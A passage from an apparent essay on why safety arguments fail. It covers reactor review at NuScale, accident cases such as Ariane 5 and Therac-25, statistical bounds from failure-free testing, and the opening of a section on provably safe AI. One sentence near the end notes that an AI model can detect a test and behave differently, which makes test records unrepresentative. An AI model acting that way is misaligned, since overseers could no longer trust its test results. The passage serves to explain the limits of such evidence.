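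The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that US law requires to review reactor designs, raised the dilution problem in early 2020. By then the NRC's staff had settled all 34 questions left open in their review of possible accidents. ACRS agreed with their answers, but its *Summary Report* (2020) said a new issue remained. On February 27, after ACRS had noted the dilution in meetings, NuScale wrote an internal report on its error, according to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*.

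NuScale had examined whether the core would stay under water, and the design had ample margin there. It had also studied how boron moves after the emergency valves open, but its safety report did not analyse how an accident caused by boron-diluted water in the downcomer would unfold. The calculated risk of core damage, which excluded boron dilution, was 3 × 10^-10 per module per year, or about once in three billion years. ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (June 2020) concluded that the large safety margins "cannot be substantiated at this time".

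NuScale responded by changing the settings that open the emergency valves and adding holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that water with boron could mix into the downcomer. The NRC engineer Shanlai Lu formally objected to approving this. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, argued that the changes made no significant difference to the boron once the emergency valves had opened. Lu's supervisor agreed that the water level is below the holes by then. Lu warned that an operator who pumped in more water at that stage could drive the diluted water into the core. Lu estimated the yearly risk by multiplying three numbers:

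- 0.001, for an event that opens the valves
- 0.33, for the share of the fuel cycle in which there is enough boron for dilution to matter
- 0.001 to 0.01, for an operator adding water when it is dangerous

The product is between 3.3 × 10^-7 and 3.3 × 10^-6, at least 1,000 times NuScale's figure. Lu's report gives an upper end ten times as high, which does not follow from these numbers.

Lu's supervisor replied that adding water would take several deliberate steps, and that the conditions for a damaging surge were highly unlikely. Even Lu's highest figure meets the NRC's benchmark of 10^-4. The dispute therefore doesn't establish that the plant would have been dangerous. But it is a good reason to distrust a calculated risk of one in three billion, because such a calculation can't include an accident nobody has thought of.

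In July 2020, ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* supported approval but left any company that wanted to build the plant to develop a safe recovery procedure. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020), Jose March-Leuba, the member who led the committee's work on boron, listed three scenarios that apparently nobody had fully analysed and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to license any plant until someone had done so.

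NuScale put riser holes at several heights in its later, more powerful US460 and added baskets of boron that dissolves into the returning water, a passive device of the kind Lu had suggested. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), ACRS considered the problem solved, although the calculated margin was small, and recommended that NuScale work out how conservative its assumptions were. Outside reviewers had found this environment gap on paper, years before it could have been found in a working plant, and NuScale fixed it without giving up the passive design.

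### What US rules require

US regulation 10 CFR 50.43(e) requires evidence before approval of reactor designs that use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to stay safe. The designer can provide it in one of two ways. The first is to show, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these, that each safety feature works and that the features affect each other acceptably, and to have enough data to check the computer models across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The second is to test a prototype plant across the same range.

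The requirement about how features affect each other matters most for NuScale. Condensing steam cools the core well, and boron absorbs neutrons well, but together they produced the dilution problem. The rule lets a designer combine analysis with tests of separate parts, so not every new reactor needs an EBR-II-style test. NRC staff, for example, cited trial runs of NuScale's valves as evidence under this rule.

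Sometimes a passive feature justifies dropping a requirement. NuScale's plant can handle the accidents it was designed for without electricity, so the NRC's staff recommended exempting it from several rules on emergency power. This seems reasonable because the exemption covers only emergency power, which the design makes unnecessary, and rests on analysis of that point.

### The push for lighter review

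US policy has since moved towards broader regulatory relief. On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued four executive orders on nuclear power. One, on reactor testing, cited prototypes with passive safety mechanisms. Another ordered a reform of the NRC and directed ACRS to focus on what is new or noteworthy in each design. In February 2026, the Department of Energy created an exclusion that lets qualifying advanced reactors skip a detailed environmental review, partly because it expected their safety features, fuel and limited radioactive content to keep the consequences of an accident small.

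Supporters argue that the old process was too slow for the risks involved. The Breakthrough Institute complained in *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* that NuScale's first design took five years and a 12,000-page application to win approval from the NRC's staff in 2020, even though it resembles reactors that the agency has regulated for decades. The US460 took just under two years. ACRS held 70% fewer meetings on it and wrote one letter instead of 28, mainly because it reviewed only what had changed. But it could limit its review in this way because the slow first review had already found the problems, including the boron. The approval also doesn't guarantee a licence to build or operate a plant, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025) explains.

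The best argument against lighter review is that reactors with the most inherent and passive features often have the least operating experience. ACRS (2026) welcomed the instruction to focus on what is new, but warned that some features need to be confirmed by experiments that may be possible only when the plant starts up. It also found that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification, which could make an accident more likely.

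Built-in safety against one danger is also little evidence of safety against others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not* (2022) publicised a senior NRC engineer's doubts about whether NuScale's design would withstand an earthquake. Natural circulation can cool the reactor core, but it does not strengthen the building. Regulators can fairly drop a check when a designer shows that the danger it guards against is gone, but calling a design "passive" is no reason to shorten the rest of the review.

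### Inherently safer chemical plants

In the 1970s, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that companies should remove hazards from their plants instead of adding equipment to control them. His best-known slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak." A factory that stores one tonne of a poisonous liquid instead of a hundred can't spill more than one tonne at once, even if every valve and alarm fails. Engineers can also use a less harmful substance, lower the temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to make mistakes.

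Storing less of a hazardous liquid is one of the strongest forms of safety by construction, because nobody needs to test whether liquid that isn't there will leak. But a plant is inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard. A smaller tank needs more deliveries, and workers can spill the liquid each time they connect a hose. A solvent that doesn't burn may be more poisonous than one that does. For this reason, Kletz preferred "inherently safer" to "inherently safe".

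Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the classic example. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. Some could also burn. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs neither poisoned people nor burned. Midgley demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

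The claims that CFCs were nontoxic and nonflammable were correct, and more tests of either property would only have confirmed them. But in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from that light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

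This was a specification gap, because the specification covered people in the kitchen but not the atmosphere. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in the kitchen also made them harmful in the atmosphere. Many household refrigerators now use isobutane, which hardly affects ozone but is flammable. Manufacturers limit the fire risk in the way Kletz recommended, by putting very little of it in each refrigerator.

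## Accident investigations

A crash happens in seconds, whereas the damage from CFCs took decades to appear. Investigators can often reconstruct a crash closely enough to find where a design argument that seemed sound stopped applying.

Fifteen bulkheads divided the *Titanic* into sixteen compartments so that it would float with any two neighbouring compartments flooded, or with the first four. In 1911 *The Shipbuilder*, a trade magazine, wrote that closing the watertight doors would make the ship "practically unsinkable". In April 1912 an iceberg opened at least the first five compartments. The bow sank until water spilled over the bulkheads, and about 1,500 people died. The compartments worked as the designers had calculated, but the designers had not allowed for damage that long, so this was an environment gap.

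### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. Two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, measured its orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might be too large to convert, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They left the other three unprotected because physics limited the values or the margin seemed large. One of the three was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed and had stayed safely below the limit on Ariane 4.

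Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a number based on that speed overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit ran the same program and failed the same way about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

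The calculation that failed was needed only to align the units before launch. It kept running after lift-off only so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

This was a change gap, because the old argument didn't cover the new rocket. The backup unit didn't help because a second copy protects against random hardware failures, and both copies had the same design error.

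Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding an inertial reference unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned flight. After the accident, such a simulation reproduced the failure. The project originally planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so even a proof that the software met its specification might have missed the problem.

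Outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the decision to leave three variables unprotected, because the source code did not explain it and it was hard to find in the large amount of documentation. The Inquiry Board recommended including outsiders in future reviews and having reviewers examine "the substance of arguments" instead of checking that someone had done the verification.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

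Spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) and thrust reversers help an aircraft stop after landing, but they can bring it down if they deploy in the air. In May 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. The Airbus A320 guarded against this danger with automatic conditions that the pilots could not override. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists them:

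- *Spoilers*: both main landing gear legs are compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- *Reversers*: both main landing gear legs are compressed.

On September 14, 1993, the crew of a Lufthansa A320 approaching Warsaw heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. Meanwhile the wind had shifted to a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit.

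The crew landed in heavy rain with the right wing low to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg did not compress enough to register until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The pilot tried the brakes at once, but they did not work because the wheels were not yet turning fast enough. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

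The braking logic had met its specification throughout, but the specification had a gap. Safety required the spoilers and reversers to stay shut in the air and deploy promptly on the ground, and the specified criterion for being on the ground did not fit this landing.

The delay may have decided the outcome. Once all the systems were working, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, the distance needed to stop from its speed at first touchdown, 87.5 metres per second, is

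87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 metres

The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left at that point. This rough estimate is optimistic, because an aircraft cannot brake as hard while its wings still carry some of its weight.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as a contributing factor. Its judgement of the crew is fair, because their instruments showed the tailwind and they could still have abandoned the landing. But designers also have to expect fast landings on one set of wheels, and simulating these on a flooded runway would probably have revealed the problem. The commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, which would have helped in Warsaw but would also have let pilots deploy the reversers in the air by mistake.

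### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. There was never an official investigation, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with a filter behind it. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and could badly injure a patient if the target and filter were not in place. The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent such accidents. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

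AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without justification. This was a boundary gap, because the analysis excluded errors in the software that had become the main safeguard.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. The program checked for edits only during the first part of that time, so it missed the correction and fired a strong beam without spreading it out. The beam overwhelmed the sensors, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was much too low. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed.

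The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital started using the machine again on April 7. Four days later the same thing happened to a second man, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will, and they found that it depended on how fast the operator typed.

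The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, because the students made unusual edits. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was hurt. This is unusually good evidence that removing the hardware protection from the Therac-25 mattered, because the same software error occurred with and without it.

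Tests with fast typists could have caught this bug. But Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, argued that fixing bugs one at a time does not make such a machine safe. Another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, supports this. A better check would have been to assume that the software selects the wrong mode and ask what else would stop the beam. In September 1985 an outside consultant had recommended a separate device to check the position of the turntable that held the target and filter. AECL had not installed one by the time of the Tyler accidents, though it is unclear whether that device alone would have prevented them.

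Because of AECL's safety figures, people were also less likely to investigate. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not make it fail. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. Leveson and Turner learned this from the physicist's later report.

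### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

In 2025 Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy, the software that processes requests to their websites, to a new one written in Rust. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Raves About Performance Gains After Rust Rewrite* quotes Cloudflare's engineers saying that the new framework "eliminates entire classes of bugs", such as memory errors.

On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare made a routine query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query produced a list of traits that the company's bot detector used to score how likely a visitor was to be a program. The list normally had about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the proxy's limit of 200. The Rust code that checked the file returned an error, and the calling code used *unwrap*, a method that takes the result if there is one and otherwise stops the program.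 Visitors to many sites got error pages for about three hours.

The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on an updated part of the database and sometimes not, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This slowed diagnosis. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack.

Rust's memory safety guarantee held throughout. Stopping on an error doesn't corrupt memory, and it can be the right response if carrying on would be dangerous. But Cloudflare's customers also needed the service to stay up, which memory safety doesn't guarantee, so taking "memory-safe" to mean "reliable" left a specification gap. The old proxy kept running when it received the file but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have blocked many real people.

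Loading an oversized file in a test would have exposed the fault, and a gradual rollout would have limited the damage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that the company sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds, although it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees. By May 2026, Cloudflare had introduced staged rollouts for most internal configuration changes and banned *unwrap* from almost all code outside tests.

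A second outage, on December 5, 2025, is evidence in Rust's favour. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers had switched off a testing tool, which triggered an old bug in the previous proxy, written in Lua. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's traffic. The error did not occur in the Rust replacement, and Cloudflare said strong type systems prevent errors of this kind. Two outages that point in opposite directions are too few to establish how much Rust improves reliability. That requires field data from many programs.

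### What case reports can and cannot show

One well-documented accident can refute a claim that a design cannot fail in a certain way, but estimating how often the design fails requires counts of both accidents and safe uses.

Even the number of accidents is hard to establish. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration heard of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At first, hospitals using the Therac-25 did not know about each other's accidents.

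Accidents that a design prevents usually leave no report. Nobody knows how many times the A320's conditions have stopped a reverser from opening in flight, so the Warsaw crash alone is a poor reason to remove them. The public mostly knows about the problem that the Ariane reviews missed, although the reviews had caught thousands of others before the flight, according to the Inquiry Board.

Famous cases can also be unrepresentative. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents came from faulty requirements, such as ones that omitted a possible situation. An engineer who studied only the Therac-25 might spend too much time looking for coding errors and not enough questioning the requirements.

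Hindsight can make a missing check look more obvious than it was. Before the Warsaw crash, a tester would have had to pick that combination of speed, rain, tailwind and bank angle from a huge number of possible landings. This defense is much weaker for Ariane 5, because the missing test only had to reproduce the flight the rocket was about to make.

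## Failure-free testing and operating records

A complete record of a well-made system's use may contain no failures, but this doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. How low a rate such a record supports depends mainly on the number of trials.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

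(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

A tester who has seen no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a record unlikely. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the largest value left satisfies e^(−np) = 0.05. Then np = ln 20, which is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

p ≤ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record doesn't show that it is.

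The same rule works for hours of operation. Requirements for the most critical airliner systems often allow less than one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not find this unreasonable, because even at that rate there is about a 10% chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But to support the requirement by testing alone, engineers would need 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

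Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways round this problem. One was to extrapolate from debugging. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough for a flight control system, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

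Another way was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agreed on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that three particular versions fail independently would take as long as the test the engineers wanted to avoid.

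Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by working out what a tester should believe after a test without failures. A tester who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. A tester with a good reason to trust the program can expect more, but most of that confidence comes from the prior reason rather than the test.

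A developer might answer that the same design method has worked on every previous project. On similar assumptions, after n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project therefore still has about an 8% chance of failing.

Littlewood and Strigini still held this view when they looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers had to worry more about whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers were right. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

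These results are a good argument for verification, because a proof covers inputs that no tester would reach in 340,000 years. But the results don't show how much confidence a proof deserves.

### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Engineers can make a proof more useful by combining it with tests. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses protection systems in which either of two channels can bring a plant to a safe state. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

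Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Testers can estimate p_A, the probability that A fails when the plant needs it. B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Let p_B be the probability that B is *not* perfect, which a proof can help to reduce. The argument then has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
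2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't make A more or less likely to fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

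If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6. By the rule above, testers need about 30,000 clean demands to support the figure for A. Supporting 10^-6 directly would take 3 million, so the proof reduces the testing by 99%. But without any testing, p_A could be as high as 1, and the bound would rise to 1%.

Nobody can multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels in this way, because an input that is difficult for one may be difficult for the other too. Even with a possibly perfect channel, the result depends on several conditions:

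- *A proof of the right property*: a specification gap can leave B imperfect despite a valid proof, so the estimate of p_B has to allow for one.
- *Realistic tests*: each kind of demand has to come up in testing as often as in real use, and testers need a reliable way of telling right answers from wrong ones.
- *Separate channels*: A and B must share almost no equipment or assumptions.
- *Separate doubts*: an assessor's uncertainty about p_A must not be linked to the uncertainty about p_B. If A fails a test, for example, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both.

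An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why separation matters. Its engines began to run out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty, because the fuel computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. An independent device also measured the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer did not act on the device's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed.

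Littlewood and Rushby account for shared causes by adding a term C to the bound. They suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value, which is also the recommended limit for such claims about British nuclear plants. The total in the example is then 10^-5 + 10^-6, which is eleven times the product alone, and more work on the proof would hardly reduce it.

They also admit that nobody has experience estimating the probability that a design is imperfect, so the 1% is a judgement. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later returned to the problem of linked doubts. Littlewood and Rushby describe one solution, which is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10^-4 and 90% sure that p_B is too can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8.

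### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to any calculation of a very small risk. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand:

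10^-9 × 0.99 + 10^-3 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-5

This is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation from 10^-9 to 10^-12 would barely change the risk, but a review that halved the chance of a flaw would halve it. The same applies to NuScale's calculated risk of core damage, which did not include boron dilution.

The 1% figure may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Engineering arguments may be better or worse than biomedical papers, but OCB2's faulty proof lasted fourteen years in a field where many people look for mistakes.

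Ord and colleagues reject the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated, because when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. People can also still be reassured even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument helps. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound with probability 10^-4, and the second term falls from 10^-5 to 10^-7.

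The risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. It may be small, since a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, as happened with OAEP. Tests can help with the estimate. After 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand per use, whether or not the argument is sound. Littlewood and Rushby use the same product for a single carefully verified program, multiplying the chance that it is imperfect by its failure rate if it is. A developer who skips the tests because there is a proof has no evidence about that failure rate.

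### Rust in Android

Google has far more data on Rust from Android, its phone operating system, than Cloudflare's two outages could provide. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety faults had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The number of these faults also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share fell not only because other faults became more common.

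This compares Android with its own past, so it includes the effect of everything else Google changed in those years. Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million lines.

The one Rust fault was a near miss in 2025, a buffer overflow in a library called CrabbyAVIF that Google fixed before any public release. One fault is a tiny sample, but chance cannot explain the difference between Rust and C and C++. If faults turn up independently, finding one is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to about 4.7. That is roughly one per million lines, which is still 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

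The age of the code is a more serious problem for the comparison. Attackers and researchers have had many years to search the C and C++ code, while most of the Rust is recent, so some of its faults may not have been found yet. Faults can go unnoticed even in heavily used code, as Microsoft's researchers showed in November 2026 when they found some in Rust's core libraries. Google's programmers also did not choose a language at random for each task, and they may have used Rust for parts that were easier to get right. These factors make the exact ratio unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 1,000.

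About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in "unsafe" blocks. If this code were as faulty as C, Google should have found about 200 vulnerabilities in it. Vander Stoep suggests that it has fewer partly because reviewers examine it more closely. The low fault rate may therefore depend on this closer review, which developers would drop if they trusted the language completely.

Google's figures on rolled-back changes allow a fairer comparison. Its programmers had to roll back medium-sized and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Both groups of changes were recent and similar in size, and many of the same people wrote in both languages. The choice of tasks could explain part of the difference, but this is decent evidence that Rust code is more reliable in general, not just more memory-safe.

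Vander Stoep does not argue for relying on Rust alone. Android's usual memory allocator, Scudo, places inaccessible regions around some blocks of memory. With Scudo, attackers could not exploit the overflow in CrabbyAVIF, which instead caused a noticeable crash. Some Android devices use a different allocator, and Google is working with their makers to require Scudo.

### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method, in which they write an abstract specification and refine it step by step until a tool can translate it into code. They prove that each step agrees with the one before. For line 14, they wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code.

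*25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that SACEM, a train control project of the 1980s, gave the Paris transport operator, RATP, some reason to doubt its conventional methods of validating software.

In the B method, proof replaces unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. The development process in Atelier B (2001) still includes integration tests, which check that the parts work together, and validation tests of the whole.

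According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete, either in these later tests or in operation, and the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. If leaving out the unit tests had let many faults through, the later tests would probably have caught some. The record therefore supports replacing unit tests with proof in this kind of project, but not dropping the later tests, since the engineers ran them all.

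Line 14's operating record is too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Nine years are about 79,000 hours, so with no failures the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 4 × 10^-5 per hour. If 100 copies of the software had run continuously for those nine years, the bound would be 4 × 10^-7. Littlewood and Strigini mention a requirement of 10^-12 per hour for a safety-critical processor on urban trains, which is hundreds of thousands of times stricter than even the 100-copy bound. Any confidence that line 14 meets such a target has to come mainly from the proof and the design.

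There is also no comparison group, because nobody built the same system again with unit tests and no proof. Line 14's customer took software safety unusually seriously, and the software ran for years without a new version. Either fact could help explain the good record. People with a stake in the method have also written much of its history. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the B method with more than 25 years of reliability, and CLEARSY develops and distributes the tool.

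### A survey of deployed verified systems

A single success might be luck, so it helps to look at many projects. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 30 systems that people use, including compilers, operating systems, aircraft software and a nuclear protection system. The survey drew on a literature search and a questionnaire, which produced 10 relevant systems from 20 replies.

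For the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, engineers used the B method and skipped unit tests, as on line 14. A machine checked that the code matched the formal model, but people had to check by hand that the model matched the written requirements, so errors could have entered at that step.

A company in the Netherlands relied on unit tests and code review to check the emergency software for a road tunnel. After the tunnel opened, researchers analysed the software formally and found a serious fault that could make it lock up under a rare combination of events and timing. A doctoral student did the modelling and analysis in two weeks. This is a good reason to use formal methods as well as tests, and the shuttle similarly shows why proofs should be supplemented with human review.

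The survey shows that teams in many industries can build and deploy verified software, but not how much less often such software fails. Huang and colleagues had no matched group of unverified systems, and they included only systems that reached users, so projects that failed earlier are missing. For proprietary products, they often had to rely on documents or interviews from the developers, who have little reason to publicise faults in their products.

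A better survey would follow verified systems from the start of each project and record where each fault lay. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. HACL*'s developers have supplied one such figure, two specification errors in nine years, but a reliable rate would need similar counts from many projects.

### When use shifts or an attacker chooses the inputs

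All these bounds assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. Suppose a program handles 10,000 requests without failing, but only 10 of them are in Arabic. The bound on its overall failure rate is 3/10,000. If a new customer sends only Arabic text, only those 10 trials are relevant, and the bound is 3/10. More generally, if no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as before, the bound rises from 3/n to at most 3k/n. For inputs that never came up before, there is no such k, and the record gives no bound.

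Engineers rarely know k. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict it in another. Ariane 4's good record could not have shown how its software would behave at Ariane 5's horizontal speed. Changing the program causes a similar problem, because even a bug fix can introduce a new fault. A cautious tester then has to restart the count of failure-free tests, unless there is strong evidence that the change did not affect the rest of the program.

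An attacker can make the bound useless by choosing inputs, without changing the program or how other people use it. Suppose a fault occurs on one input in 10^12. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and normal users might never trigger it. An attacker who finds the input by reading the code can send it every time, which raises the failure rate from 10^-12 to 1.

An attacker weakens the formulas for combining evidence in the same way. If the attacker can always make channel A fail, p_A becomes 1 and the two-channel bound rises from 10^-6 to 10^-2, which is the probability that channel B is imperfect. In the example from Ord and colleagues, if the attacker can exploit any flaw in the argument, the risk when the argument is flawed rises from 10^-3 to nearly 1, and the total risk rises from 10^-5 to about 10^-2.

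A proof that covers all inputs doesn't weaken in this way, which makes it especially valuable against attackers. But attackers can also look for ways around the environment model, as they did with quantum key distribution. Years of operation without failures are better evidence about that risk if capable people were trying to break the system during that time, as they were with Android.

The system being tested can also make the tests unrepresentative of use, as when an AI model detects a test and behaves differently. More tests of the same kind would not help, because 3/n would bound only the model's failure rate when it detects that it is being tested.

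## Theorems about safe AI agents

Some researchers want proofs about AI systems, so that confidence in a system doesn't depend only on how it behaves in tests. Like theorems about software, their theorems hold only under certain assumptions, but these are often assumptions about people, such as what they want and how often they make mistakes.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the Guaranteed Safe AI framework in 2024. Under this framework, an AI system does not act on the world directly. It proposes an action or a plan, which has to pass a check with three components:

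- *World model*: a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. This is the environment model.
- *Safety specification*: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier*: a program that produces a proof, open to outside audit, that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

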